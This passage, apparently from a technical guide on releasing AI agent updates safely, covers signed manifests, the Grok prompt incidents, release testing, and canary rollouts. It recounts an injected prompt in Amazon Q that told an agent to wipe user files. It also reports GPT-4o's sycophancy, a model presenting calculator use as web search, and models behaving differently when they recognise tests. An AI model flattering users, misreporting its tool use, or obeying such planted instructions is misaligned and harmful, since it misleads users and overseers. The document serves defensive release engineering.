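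The manifest slows small changes because even a one-word prompt edit requires a new manifest and new signatures. A team that edits prompts every week, like the one at LinkedIn, would have to collect signatures every week.

### Who signs the manifest

The following proposal adapts TUF's roles to agents. It does not describe any operator's practice, and the numbers are only examples.

| Role | What it signs | Who holds the keys | Signatures needed |
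|---|---|---|---|
| Root | List of all keys and thresholds | Senior staff in different departments | 3 of 5 |
| Component | One kind of part, such as prompts or a supplier's tools | Team or supplier that makes the part | 1 of 2 |
| Engineering approval | Release manifest | Engineers who assemble releases | 1 of 3 |
| Testing approval | The same manifest | Testers who did not build the release | 1 of 3 |
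| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current records | Release staff | 1 of 2 |
| Timestamp | Short-lived record of the newest snapshot | Automated server | 1 of 1 |

As in TUF, only the timestamp key has to be online. Someone who steals the prompt team's key can sign a new prompt, but hosts will not load it because no approved manifest lists it.

The two approval roles replace TUF's targets role. An ordinary threshold, such as any two of six keys, would let two engineers approve their own change because it doesn't matter who holds the keys. With separate roles, the host can require one signature from each group. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes a similar pair of signatures for software packages, one from the publisher and one from the registry that distributes the package. McCann compared eight existing package systems and found none that requires both signatures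 and checks them at installation.

The approvers' signing program should also show them the exact differences between releases 41 and 42. It should run on a separate machine from the one that assembles releases, so that an intruder on the assembly machine cannot hide a change. The testers could also sign their results, and the host could then refuse any release without a signed test result. CoSAI recommends this kind of statement, in which a named person or organization vouches for a particular property of a model, such as its score on a test.

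For urgent repairs, two on-call employees could carry their signing keys on small hardware devices, so they could sign without going to a safe. A password that let one person skip the second signature would be faster, but a hurried or angry employee could also use it.

### Grok's three prompt failures in 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also replies to posts on X. In February 2025, its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin, an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Users noticed the instruction because xAI let them view Grok's prompts, and the company removed it.

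Requiring two signatures would probably have stopped the change, since that employee would have had to convince a colleague first. Requiring only one would not have helped if the employee could sign alone. Openness led to the correction only after the change had been made.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, this stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of the replies, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. In its eventual statement, printed by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorized and said that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", without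 explaining how. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

This time xAI already had a review process, but its servers apparently accepted a prompt that had not gone through it. If the servers had required two signatures, they would have rejected the prompt, unless the person who changed it also had enough access to turn off the check. A public log would have recorded the change immediately, but at that hour probably only an automatic alarm could have led to a response before users saw the results.

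The third failure began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, when xAI updated some of the code behind Grok. The next day Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update had unexpectedly added outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. Engineers identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering.

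A deliberate change may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had changed the system prompt that same Monday, telling Grok to assume viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them. According to The Decoder, xAI temporarily withdrew its prompt after the failure but allowed such answers again on July 15.

Nothing in xAI's account suggests that the July update was unauthorized, so it would have passed a signature check. Two signers would probably have approved it too, unless one of them had read the final prompt. A manifest could have stopped it if staff had approved a hash of the prompt they intended and the host had then hashed the prompt the new code produced, because the extra lines would have caused a mismatch. But if xAI's software had automatically signed whatever the new code produced, the manifest would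 have included the extra lines. xAI's public record of its prompts did not reveal the problem either. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness never appeared in that record.

### The malicious prompt in Amazon Q

In July 2025, an intruder put a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent available as a VS Code extension. The prompt told an agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the incident, based partly on the account of the intruder, who claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater".

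AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to inappropriate permissions on a stored access token, which AWS's build system used to reach the extension's source code. An intruder used the token to add code to the public repository, and the release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. A syntax error prevented the added code from running. AWS replaced the token, withdrew the version and told customers to update to 1.85.0.

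The intruder added the code on July 13, and Amazon released it on July 17, according to Red Hot Cyber. mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025) reports that security researchers alerted Amazon on July 23 and that Amazon released a clean version the next day. Users could install the malicious version for about a week. The extension had more than 950,000 installations, though not all of them necessarily received that version. McLaughlin, writing in The Information, faulted AWS for not owning up to the incident.

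A signature did not stop this release. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), published a month earlier, explains that Microsoft's store signs every VS Code extension at publication and that VS Code checks the signature at installation by default. Version 1.84.0 would have passed because the malicious code was already in it when the store signed it. Two signers at Amazon could have stopped it by reading the changes, since a plain English instruction to delete everything is easy to recognize, but they would have approved it if they had only confirmed that the build succeeded. Public logging would have added little, because the code had been visible in a public repository for four days before Amazon released it.

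### Tools that change after approval

Agents also run code that neither the agent's developer nor its operator wrote. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an index of more than 177,000 community-made MCP tools. In November 2026, Kan, Luo and colleagues reported that all seven agent frameworks they examined, including Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, could let a tool keep its permissions after its code had changed. A tool that was harmless when the user approved it can therefore run harmful code later under the same approval. Some frameworks ask the user to confirm each use of a tool, but the user then approves only the action, not the code that will carry it out.

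Ordinary software has the same weakness. Kan and colleagues recall that a maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression library for Linux, spent about two years earning the project's trust before adding a backdoor to users' systems.

The retailer's manifest includes the code of its tools, so a host would refuse an updated tool until the retailer approved a new release. Staff can inspect the update before approving it, but they may not notice that it is harmful. Kan and colleagues found that a hash check detects a change but doesn't show whether it is harmful, and that reviewers' tools can miss deliberately disguised code. Strict checks can also delay legitimate repairs.

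If a tool runs on its supplier's server, the retailer cannot hash its code. For closed-source tools, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* hashes only the public description, which includes the name, version and interface. That hash stays the same if the supplier changes only the code. The retailer can still limit the damage, for instance by having its own payment system reject refunds above a certain amount.

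### Checking a hosted agent from outside

People who use a hosted agent cannot hash its files, so they depend on what the operator publishes or can prove. The simplest evidence is a public collection of system prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 news article, reported that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies, of those its reporters had checked, that published their prompts. Such records help outsiders connect changes in behavior to particular edits. The Decoder describes a New York Times analysis that linked shifts in Grok's political answers to dated changes in its prompt. When xAI edited the prompt again on July 15, 2025, Willison (2025) could point readers to the exact line the company had added.

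Publishing a collection of prompts cannot prove that the servers use them. xAI updated its collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing every new prompt automatically. Even with automatic publishing, users would have to trust xAI that the published prompts are the ones Grok receives.

A *transparency log* is a public list that makes the record harder to alter afterward. The operator can add entries, but a single hash covers the whole list, so outsiders who saved earlier hashes can detect whether an old entry has been changed or removed. An operator could log each release manifest, or only the manifest's hash to keep the prompt confidential. With only the hash, outsiders would learn when the release changed but not what changed. The log also cannot show which release a server is running.

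An intruder who controls a server can make it sign a false report of its installed version. *Hardware attestation* provides stronger evidence. A security chip in the server records hashes of the software as it loads, then signs them with a key that is meant never to leave the chip.

Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that its devices send to the cloud. When it announced the service, Apple promised to publish the software of every production build and record it in a transparency log (quoted in Willison, 2024). A user's device sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software recorded in that log. The main purpose is privacy, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the servers to use personal data only to answer the request and to keep none of it afterward. The same method could show users which agent release they were about to use.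 MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect Apple's releases, check the log and run a release on their own Macs.

Attestation covers only the software the chip has measured. If an operator later loads a system prompt from an unmeasured file, the prompt can change while the signed hashes stay the same. In June 2026, flyingpenguin's critical blog post *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* cited the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of a similar system at WhatsApp. The auditors rated eight flaws high-severity, and the post describes each as a way to pass attestation with an incomplete measurement. The post also objects that outsiders cannot rebuild Apple's software from source code and confirm that the result is identical. Researchers can still examine the finished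 programs Apple publishes, but this is much harder than reading source code.

Attestation also requires trust in the chipmaker. *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a question on Apple's developer forum, cites reports that the service now also uses NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centers. The developer asked whether the original privacy guarantees still applied on other companies' hardware, and what proof users would have of where Apple had processed a request.

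## Testing a candidate for unintended changes in behavior

Staff's signed approval of a release means little unless someone has tested how the agent behaves. A *candidate* is an agent release that the operator has assembled but not yet sent out. Testers can check fairly easily whether the candidate makes the intended change, because they know where to look. To find unintended changes, they have to run both the candidate and the release it would replace on many different tasks and compare how they behave.

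### Comparing two releases task by task

A *regression suite* is a set of tasks that testers run on every candidate to check that old faults have not returned. Most of the tasks come from cases that an agent mishandled, which staff save with a description of the right outcome. For the retailer, one task might be to refuse a customer who asks for a second refund on the same order.

Operators hear about only some failures, so they have to search for others. OpenAI has used models to scan past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood worsened, and then to judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the company's Model Spec. A search that starts from unhappy users will probably miss faults that users enjoy.

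In a *paired run*, testers give both releases the same tasks under the same conditions and compare the results one task at a time. If each release had its own tasks, a difference in scores might only mean that one set was harder. Pairing also reveals *negative flips*, which are tasks that the old release got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose that the retailer runs 1,000 tasks on releases 41 and 42:

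| | Release 42 right | Release 42 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release 41 right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Release 41 wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Average accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but there are 30 negative flips. If the suite resembles the retailer's real traffic of 500,000 tasks a day, release 42 would fix 25,000 tasks a day and break 15,000 that used to work. The broken tasks may also be concentrated in one category. If all 30 were gift returns, and the suite contained only 40 gift returns, the agent would now fail at least three quarters of them even though its average improved.

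According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), Nubank, a Latin American digital bank, moves a new version of one of its support agents to a live trial only if the new version's test scores are at least as good as the current version's. Release 42 would satisfy such a rule if the score were average accuracy. The retailer could add a second condition, such as a limit on negative flips for each type of request, and have someone read every flip that involves money.

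Many support tasks have no single right answer, so developers often have another model grade the results. Gupta and colleagues list known biases of these graders, which tend to give higher scores to longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. Small changes in the grading instructions can also alter the scores. Since release 42 is supposed to use fewer messages, a grader that scores long answers higher could report negative flips that no customer would notice.

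Nubank therefore measures how well graders agree before it trusts them. One of its measures, Cohen's kappa, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two graders each mark 80% of answers as correct. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, which is below the 0.8 that Gupta and colleagues give as an example of high agreement.

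### Repeating each task

Some of the 30 negative flips may come from chance variation in the model's answers. The retailer can measure this variation by running release 41 twice and comparing the results. If 25 tasks that pass in the first run fail in the second, then 30 flips are weak evidence that release 42 is worse.

Running more tasks makes small faults easier to detect. Suppose again that release 42 mishandles one extra task per thousand, and that random variation changes the result of 2.8% of tasks between runs. In a suite of 20,000 tasks, release 42 adds 20 errors, but chance typically moves the total by about 24 in either direction, so nobody could detect the fault. In a rerun of a full day's 500,000 tasks, release 42 adds 500 errors and chance typically moves the total by about 120, so the retailer could tell that something had become worse, though not which 500 tasks accounted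 for the increase.

Comparing the total number of tasks that each release completes won't reveal losses if release 42 breaks 500 tasks and fixes 500 others, since the total stays the same. To find the losses, testers have to run each task many times on both releases. A task that succeeds 20 times out of 20 on release 41 and 12 times out of 20 on release 42 has very probably become less reliable.

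Repeated runs also measure consistency, which average accuracy does not. If one release always fails the same 4% of tasks and another has a 4% chance of failing each task, both score 96% on a single try. If a task counts as passed only when the agent succeeds four times in a row, the first release still scores 96%, but the second scores about 85%. The retailer could send the first release's known problem cases to human staff, but with the second it could not predict which customers would need help.

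*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that are easy for people. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

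These figures do not carry over directly to a support agent. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images, so an agent that handles ordinary text might be steadier. But each question needs only one answer, while an agent's task can involve many steps, and an error at any step may spoil the result.

### Removing prompt lines one at a time

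When a candidate scores worse, testers can use *prompt-line ablation* to check whether a line in the system prompt is responsible. They run the suite with the full prompt, then rerun it for each line with only that line removed. If removing a line raises the score, that line was probably doing harm.

Anthropic ran ablations on Claude Code's system prompt, using a broader set of evaluations than before, and found that a line that had passed several weeks of internal testing was harmful. The company said that it would continue ablations and run a broad suite of evaluations for each model on every change to the prompt. It also told its developers to limit instructions written for a specific model to that model.

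Deleting one line at a time from a 40-line prompt requires 41 runs of the suite, including one with the full prompt, and each run needs enough repetition to separate a real difference from chance. The method can mislead when lines interact. If two lines give the same harmful instruction, deleting only one of them changes nothing. Anthropic's line caused damage in combination with other prompt changes, and testing single lines cannot show which combination matters. Testing every pair of lines would take another 780 runs.

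Operators can find unintended changes more easily by changing less at once. Gupta and colleagues describe how Nubank gives separate version numbers to an agent's instructions, step-by-step procedures, reply templates and tool descriptions. Its staff can then replace one of these and test the result, instead of rewriting the whole prompt.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ablation and paired runs can find only changes that the test suite measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had done well in its tests but made the model markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

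OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT within about a year. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in a single model. That model first learns from example answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

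The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks:

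| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
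| Conversations with expert testers | How the model "feels" in use | Some testers found its behavior slightly off |

None of the evaluations in this process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time, and the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, but nobody had turned that rule into a test that a new model had to pass. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

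The expert testers, experienced designers who knew the Model Spec well, came closest to finding the fault. Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" wrong, but they did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh a few people's impressions against the update's good scores. It launched the model because users in the trial had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

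The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- **Thursday, April 24.** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25.** The rollout was complete.
- **Sunday, April 27.** After two days of watching usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm.
- **Monday, April 28.** OpenAI began returning all users to the previous version. This took around 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.
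- **Tuesday, April 29.** The company published its first explanation at about the time the rollback ended.
- **Friday, May 2.** It published a longer account of its training, tests and decision.

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected subtle effects.

Afterward, OpenAI said it would treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It started adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

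### Why user ratings could not reveal the fault

A rating records whether a person liked an answer, and people tend to like sycophantic answers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as adapting their answers to their evaluators' quirks instead of improving the answers. A user who hears that a bad plan is brilliant may well click thumbs-up. The trial could therefore have favored the faulty model even with many more users.

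The trial was also not an independent check on the training, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up and then used thumbs-up ratings among its measures of whether the new model was better. A high score on that measure showed that the training had raised ratings, but did not show that the answers were better.

The timing of the feedback made this worse. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may rate an encouraging response positively, and that rating stays positive even if they regret the resulting decision a month later.

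Support agents have a similar problem. Nubank asks customers for a rating right after each conversation, and Gupta and colleagues warn that a team can raise this score by passing difficult cases to human staff, even though the agent then resolves fewer requests. To guard against this, Nubank also tracks how many requests its agents resolve without human help. The retailer's agents could likewise get high ratings by granting refunds they should refuse, so its testers would have to check refunds against the rules rather than customers' opinions.

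Testers can measure sycophancy without asking users. For instance, they could ask a model the same factual question twice, once as a user who believes the right answer and once as a user who believes a wrong one, and count how often the model agrees with the user both times. Running this test on both the old and new models would reveal a sharp rise in that count, even if people liked the new model.

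### Replaying past conversations

That test only works if somebody thinks of it first. OpenAI has since tried a method that depends less on foresight, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe these steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, using only those from users who allow it, and remove identifying information.
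2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the candidate write the next answer.
4. Have a model search these answers for kinds of misbehavior that are not yet on the company's list, and add any important ones.
5. Have a model grader count how often each kind of misbehavior occurs. This rate is the forecast for the new release.
6. After the release, count again in real conversations and compare.

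The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates, although they had improved the method after that model's release. They made their forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

For prohibited content, such as sexual material, the replay predicted changes in misbehavior better than a regression suite that OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Where the rate of some misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the suite, which is barely better than chance. The suite did not measure other kinds of misbehavior, so they could not be compared.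 Across all kinds, the replay was right 84% of the time.

A suite of past failures is therefore a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave in everyday use. It can still show whether a particular serious fault has returned, which a random sample might miss. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that the replay cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

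The replay's forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 in 100,000. For GPT-5.4, assuming that every rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. The replay was more accurate than that assumption for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially.

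The method's largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, and estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. They also found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehavior they knew of in the period, so this result is weak evidence that the method would find the next one.

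Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools act on the world. If the retailer replayed yesterday's tasks with working tools, release 42 could pay the same refunds again. OpenAI avoided this by having another model simulate the tools. In a test on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, it gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A second model then tried to pick the real session from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers replayed sessions with the same model that had produced them, the rates of misbehavior were also close to the real ones.

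A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which is another reason to use replayed conversations that closely resemble ordinary use.

An operator without a large archive can start from public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. A business with its own records would probably do better to use its most recent ones. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more within a single release than between releases, partly because OpenAI changed system prompts and other parts while a release was in use.

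Nobody has shown whether a replay would have stopped the GPT-4o update. The automated search might have detected constant flattery in thousands of answers. But the method generates only one new answer per conversation, so it cannot show how a person and a model influence each other over weeks, which OpenAI said it had failed to consider in April 2025.

### When the evaluator is too optimistic

Every test needs an evaluator, human or automated, to grade the results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) simulated what happens when the evaluator favors new versions, using invented numbers and no real agents. In each of 3,000 campaigns, an operator considered ten updates, each equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a beneficial update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The operator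 adopted an update only if the evidence showed an improvement of at least 0.05.

Lonkar then made the evaluator overstate each update's improvement by 0.25, so that harmful updates seemed to raise the score by 0.15. An operator who trusted the evaluator adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. In the other three, all ten updates were probably beneficial, since chance alone would produce about three such campaigns.

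Lonkar's alternative is to check the evaluator against a more trustworthy method, such as a panel of people who do not know which version they are grading. For each update, both grade a separate sample of tasks, which shows how far the evaluator overstates the improvement. The operator adopts the update only if

*d* − *w* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*) ≥ 0.05

Here *d* is the average improvement the evaluator reports on *n* tasks, and *w* is its average overstatement on the *m* tasks both have graded. The square-root terms are safety margins for chance, and *e* and *c* are the risks of error the operator accepts. Quadrupling both *n* and *m* halves the margins. With this rule, the operator adopted no harmful updates in the 3,000 campaigns.

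The rule requires large samples. With 5,000 tasks in each sample, it accepted only 53% to 76% of the beneficial updates, depending on how optimistic the evaluator was. With 20,000, it accepted all of them. Lonkar also calculated that, for each quality the operator measures, about 85,000 tasks would be enough to recognize, with high probability, a first update that beats the threshold by 0.10. For the hundredth update, the number was about 232,000. It grows because every further update is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck, so the rule becomes stricter. These are worst-case figures, but few operators could pay people to grade even a small fraction of that many tasks.

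The rule also fails if the calibration sample is unrepresentative. In another simulation, all the updates were harmful, and the evaluator overstated their effects by 0.25 in the main test but by only 0.05 in the calibration sample. A harmful update therefore appeared to improve the score by 0.10 (−0.10 + 0.25 − 0.05). The operator adopted at least one harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns, even with samples of 100,000 tasks. An operator could make this mistake by calibrating on simple questions and then releasing the agent to handle disputes.

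These results depend on the numbers Lonkar chose. When the evaluator overstated improvements by only 0.10, even the trusting operator adopted nothing harmful. The simulations cannot show how often real evaluators are wrong enough to matter. The GPT-4o trial suggests that some are, because user ratings there overstated the improvement. The expert testers could have checked those ratings by grading a sample of the same answers, which would have given OpenAI a number to compare with the users' ratings instead of a vague feeling that something was off.

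Two of Lonkar's other recommendations require far fewer resources. If engineers adjust a candidate after seeing its results, they should test the new version on fresh tasks, because they may have fitted it to the old ones. For abilities that must not decline, testers should compare each candidate with a fixed earlier release as well as with the current one. Otherwise, ten updates in a row could each lower a score by one percentage point, too little to cause concern, and leave the agent ten points worse.

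### Four compatibility checks

A candidate that behaves well in tests may still not fit the system around it. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose four checks to run before a new version becomes active. They designed the checks for robots that receive new skills as separate software modules, and tried them on a simulated robot arm, but the questions behind them apply to other agents too. The examples here are for the retailer.

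| Check | Question | Example of a failure | Possible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Can the existing system still call the new version correctly? | Release 42 writes order numbers in a format that the refund system rejects | Compatible, conditional, incompatible |
| Policy | Do the existing rules and permissions still cover what it does? | It starts changing delivery addresses, for which the retailer has no rule | Compatible, conditional, needs review, incompatible |
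| Behavioral | Does it act within expected limits? | It retries failed payments again and again | Compatible, suspicious, incompatible |
| Recovery | Can the system still recover if the new version fails? | It stores customer notes in a form that release 41 cannot read | Compatible, conditional, fragile, incompatible |

The decision depends on all four results, not only on how many tasks the candidate completes. A release that resolves more requests but needs wider permissions would go to a person for review. Much of the interface and policy checking can run automatically because it compares input formats and lists of permissions. The behavioral check, like any test suite, is limited by what people choose to test, since someone has to decide which behavior counts as suspicious. The GPT-4o update would probably have passed the other three checks, and would have passed this one too unless OpenAI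 had counted sycophancy as suspicious.

Operators can easily overlook the recovery check because it concerns the old release as much as the new one. The retailer would have to run release 42 on a test machine long enough for it to write memories and leave some work unfinished, then switch back to release 41 and check whether that release can continue from there.

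## Releasing to a small part of the fleet first

Tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in live use. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that no recorded workload fully matches live traffic. Users also keep bringing new kinds of work, so a release that handled past requests well may fail on new ones. Operators therefore give the candidate to a few agents first, and to the rest only if those agents do well. If release 42 raised the retailer's failure rate from 2% to 3%, giving it to all 10,000 agents at once would cause 5,000 extra failures a day, compared with 200 if only 400 agents received it.

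### The stages of a release

In *shadow running*, the candidate receives copies of live tasks while the current release does the actual work. Staff record what the candidate would have done, but none of it reaches a customer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses in medicine, because staff can check a model's accuracy and safety without endangering patients.

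Shadow running exposes the candidate to current data and live timing, which a replay of old conversations cannot do. In Qin and colleagues' experiments with a simulated robot arm, isolated tests found 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and shadow running found the other 40%. The isolated tests missed every case in which a new version kept retrying a failed action, because that fault appeared only under live timing. The proportions could be very different for a support agent.

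Tests that use live tasks are also harder for a model to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort sessions into tests and real use. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the sessions from every ordinary test suite, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, shadow running is more likely than an ordinary test suite to expose the worse behavior.

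The main drawbacks of shadow running are that the operator pays for two models on every copied task and the customer never sees the candidate's answer. Once the candidate asks a different question from the current release, the customer's next message no longer fits the candidate's conversation. The retailer would also have to disconnect the refund tool, as with a replay.

In the next stage, the operator's staff use the candidate internally. They can describe problems in detail, and a mistake does less harm than it would with a customer. But they know the product well and may use it in unusual ways.

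The candidate then goes to a *canary group*, the small part of a fleet that receives an update first. Real customers depend on the candidate's work, so the operator has to limit what the candidate can do. Lonkar suggests that an agent that only summarizes documents can go straight to a canary group, while one that changes records may need shadow running or a person's approval for each action. The retailer could let its canary agents answer questions freely but have staff approve their refunds.

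This is one possible plan for release 42, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Agents running release 42 | Who depends on them | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Copies that handle 5% of live tasks | Nobody | 2 days |
| Internal use | 50 extra agents | The retailer's staff | 3 days |
| Canary group | 400 | 4% of customers | 7 days |
| Wider groups | 2,000, then 5,000 | 20%, then 50% of customers | 2 days each |
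| Everyone | 10,000 | All customers | No limit |

Published advice on the size of the first live step varies. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank starts new agent versions at 1% to 5% of traffic. Nubank launched each of ten variants of its card-delivery agent at 1% and then raised the share. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises sending a prompt change to 5% to 10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the fleet. Nubank has more than 100 million customers, so 1% of its traffic provides far more evidence than 1% of the retailer's.

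### Choosing the groups

The retailer should pick its 400 canary agents at random and compare them with a *control group* of another 400 random agents that stay on release 41 over the same days. Comparing the canary with last week's results would be misleading if a holiday sale had started in between. Using a control group removes the effect of changes that influence both groups equally, but it cannot show how release 42 would handle requests of a kind that customers did not make that week. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have given little formal attention to canary releases of models when the incoming data is itself changing.

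Random choice can still leave out a small but important category. If gift returns make up 4% of requests, the canary handles about 800 of them on its first day. Even if every task were independent, the smallest rise in failures that 800 tasks in each group could reliably detect would be from 2% to about 4.5%. The retailer could choose agents at random within each category and include more of those that handle gift returns. Starting with only the easiest work would protect customers, but the retailer would learn little about how the release handles disputes.

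Some operators let users choose when they receive an update. Claude Code users can get updates immediately or use the delayed "stable" channel, and an organization can set one channel for all its staff. Early adopters then find faults before the update reaches everyone else. But they are not a random sample. If a company puts its most important work on the stable channel, nobody on the immediate channel may be doing similar work.

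### How many tasks a canary needs

Suppose the retailer wants to detect a rise in failures from 2% to 3%. It accepts a 5% risk of an alarm when the releases are equally good, and it wants an 80% chance, or *power*, of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of independent tasks required in each of two equal groups is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

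Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.03. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between rises and falls, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% power. Each group needs about 3,800 tasks.

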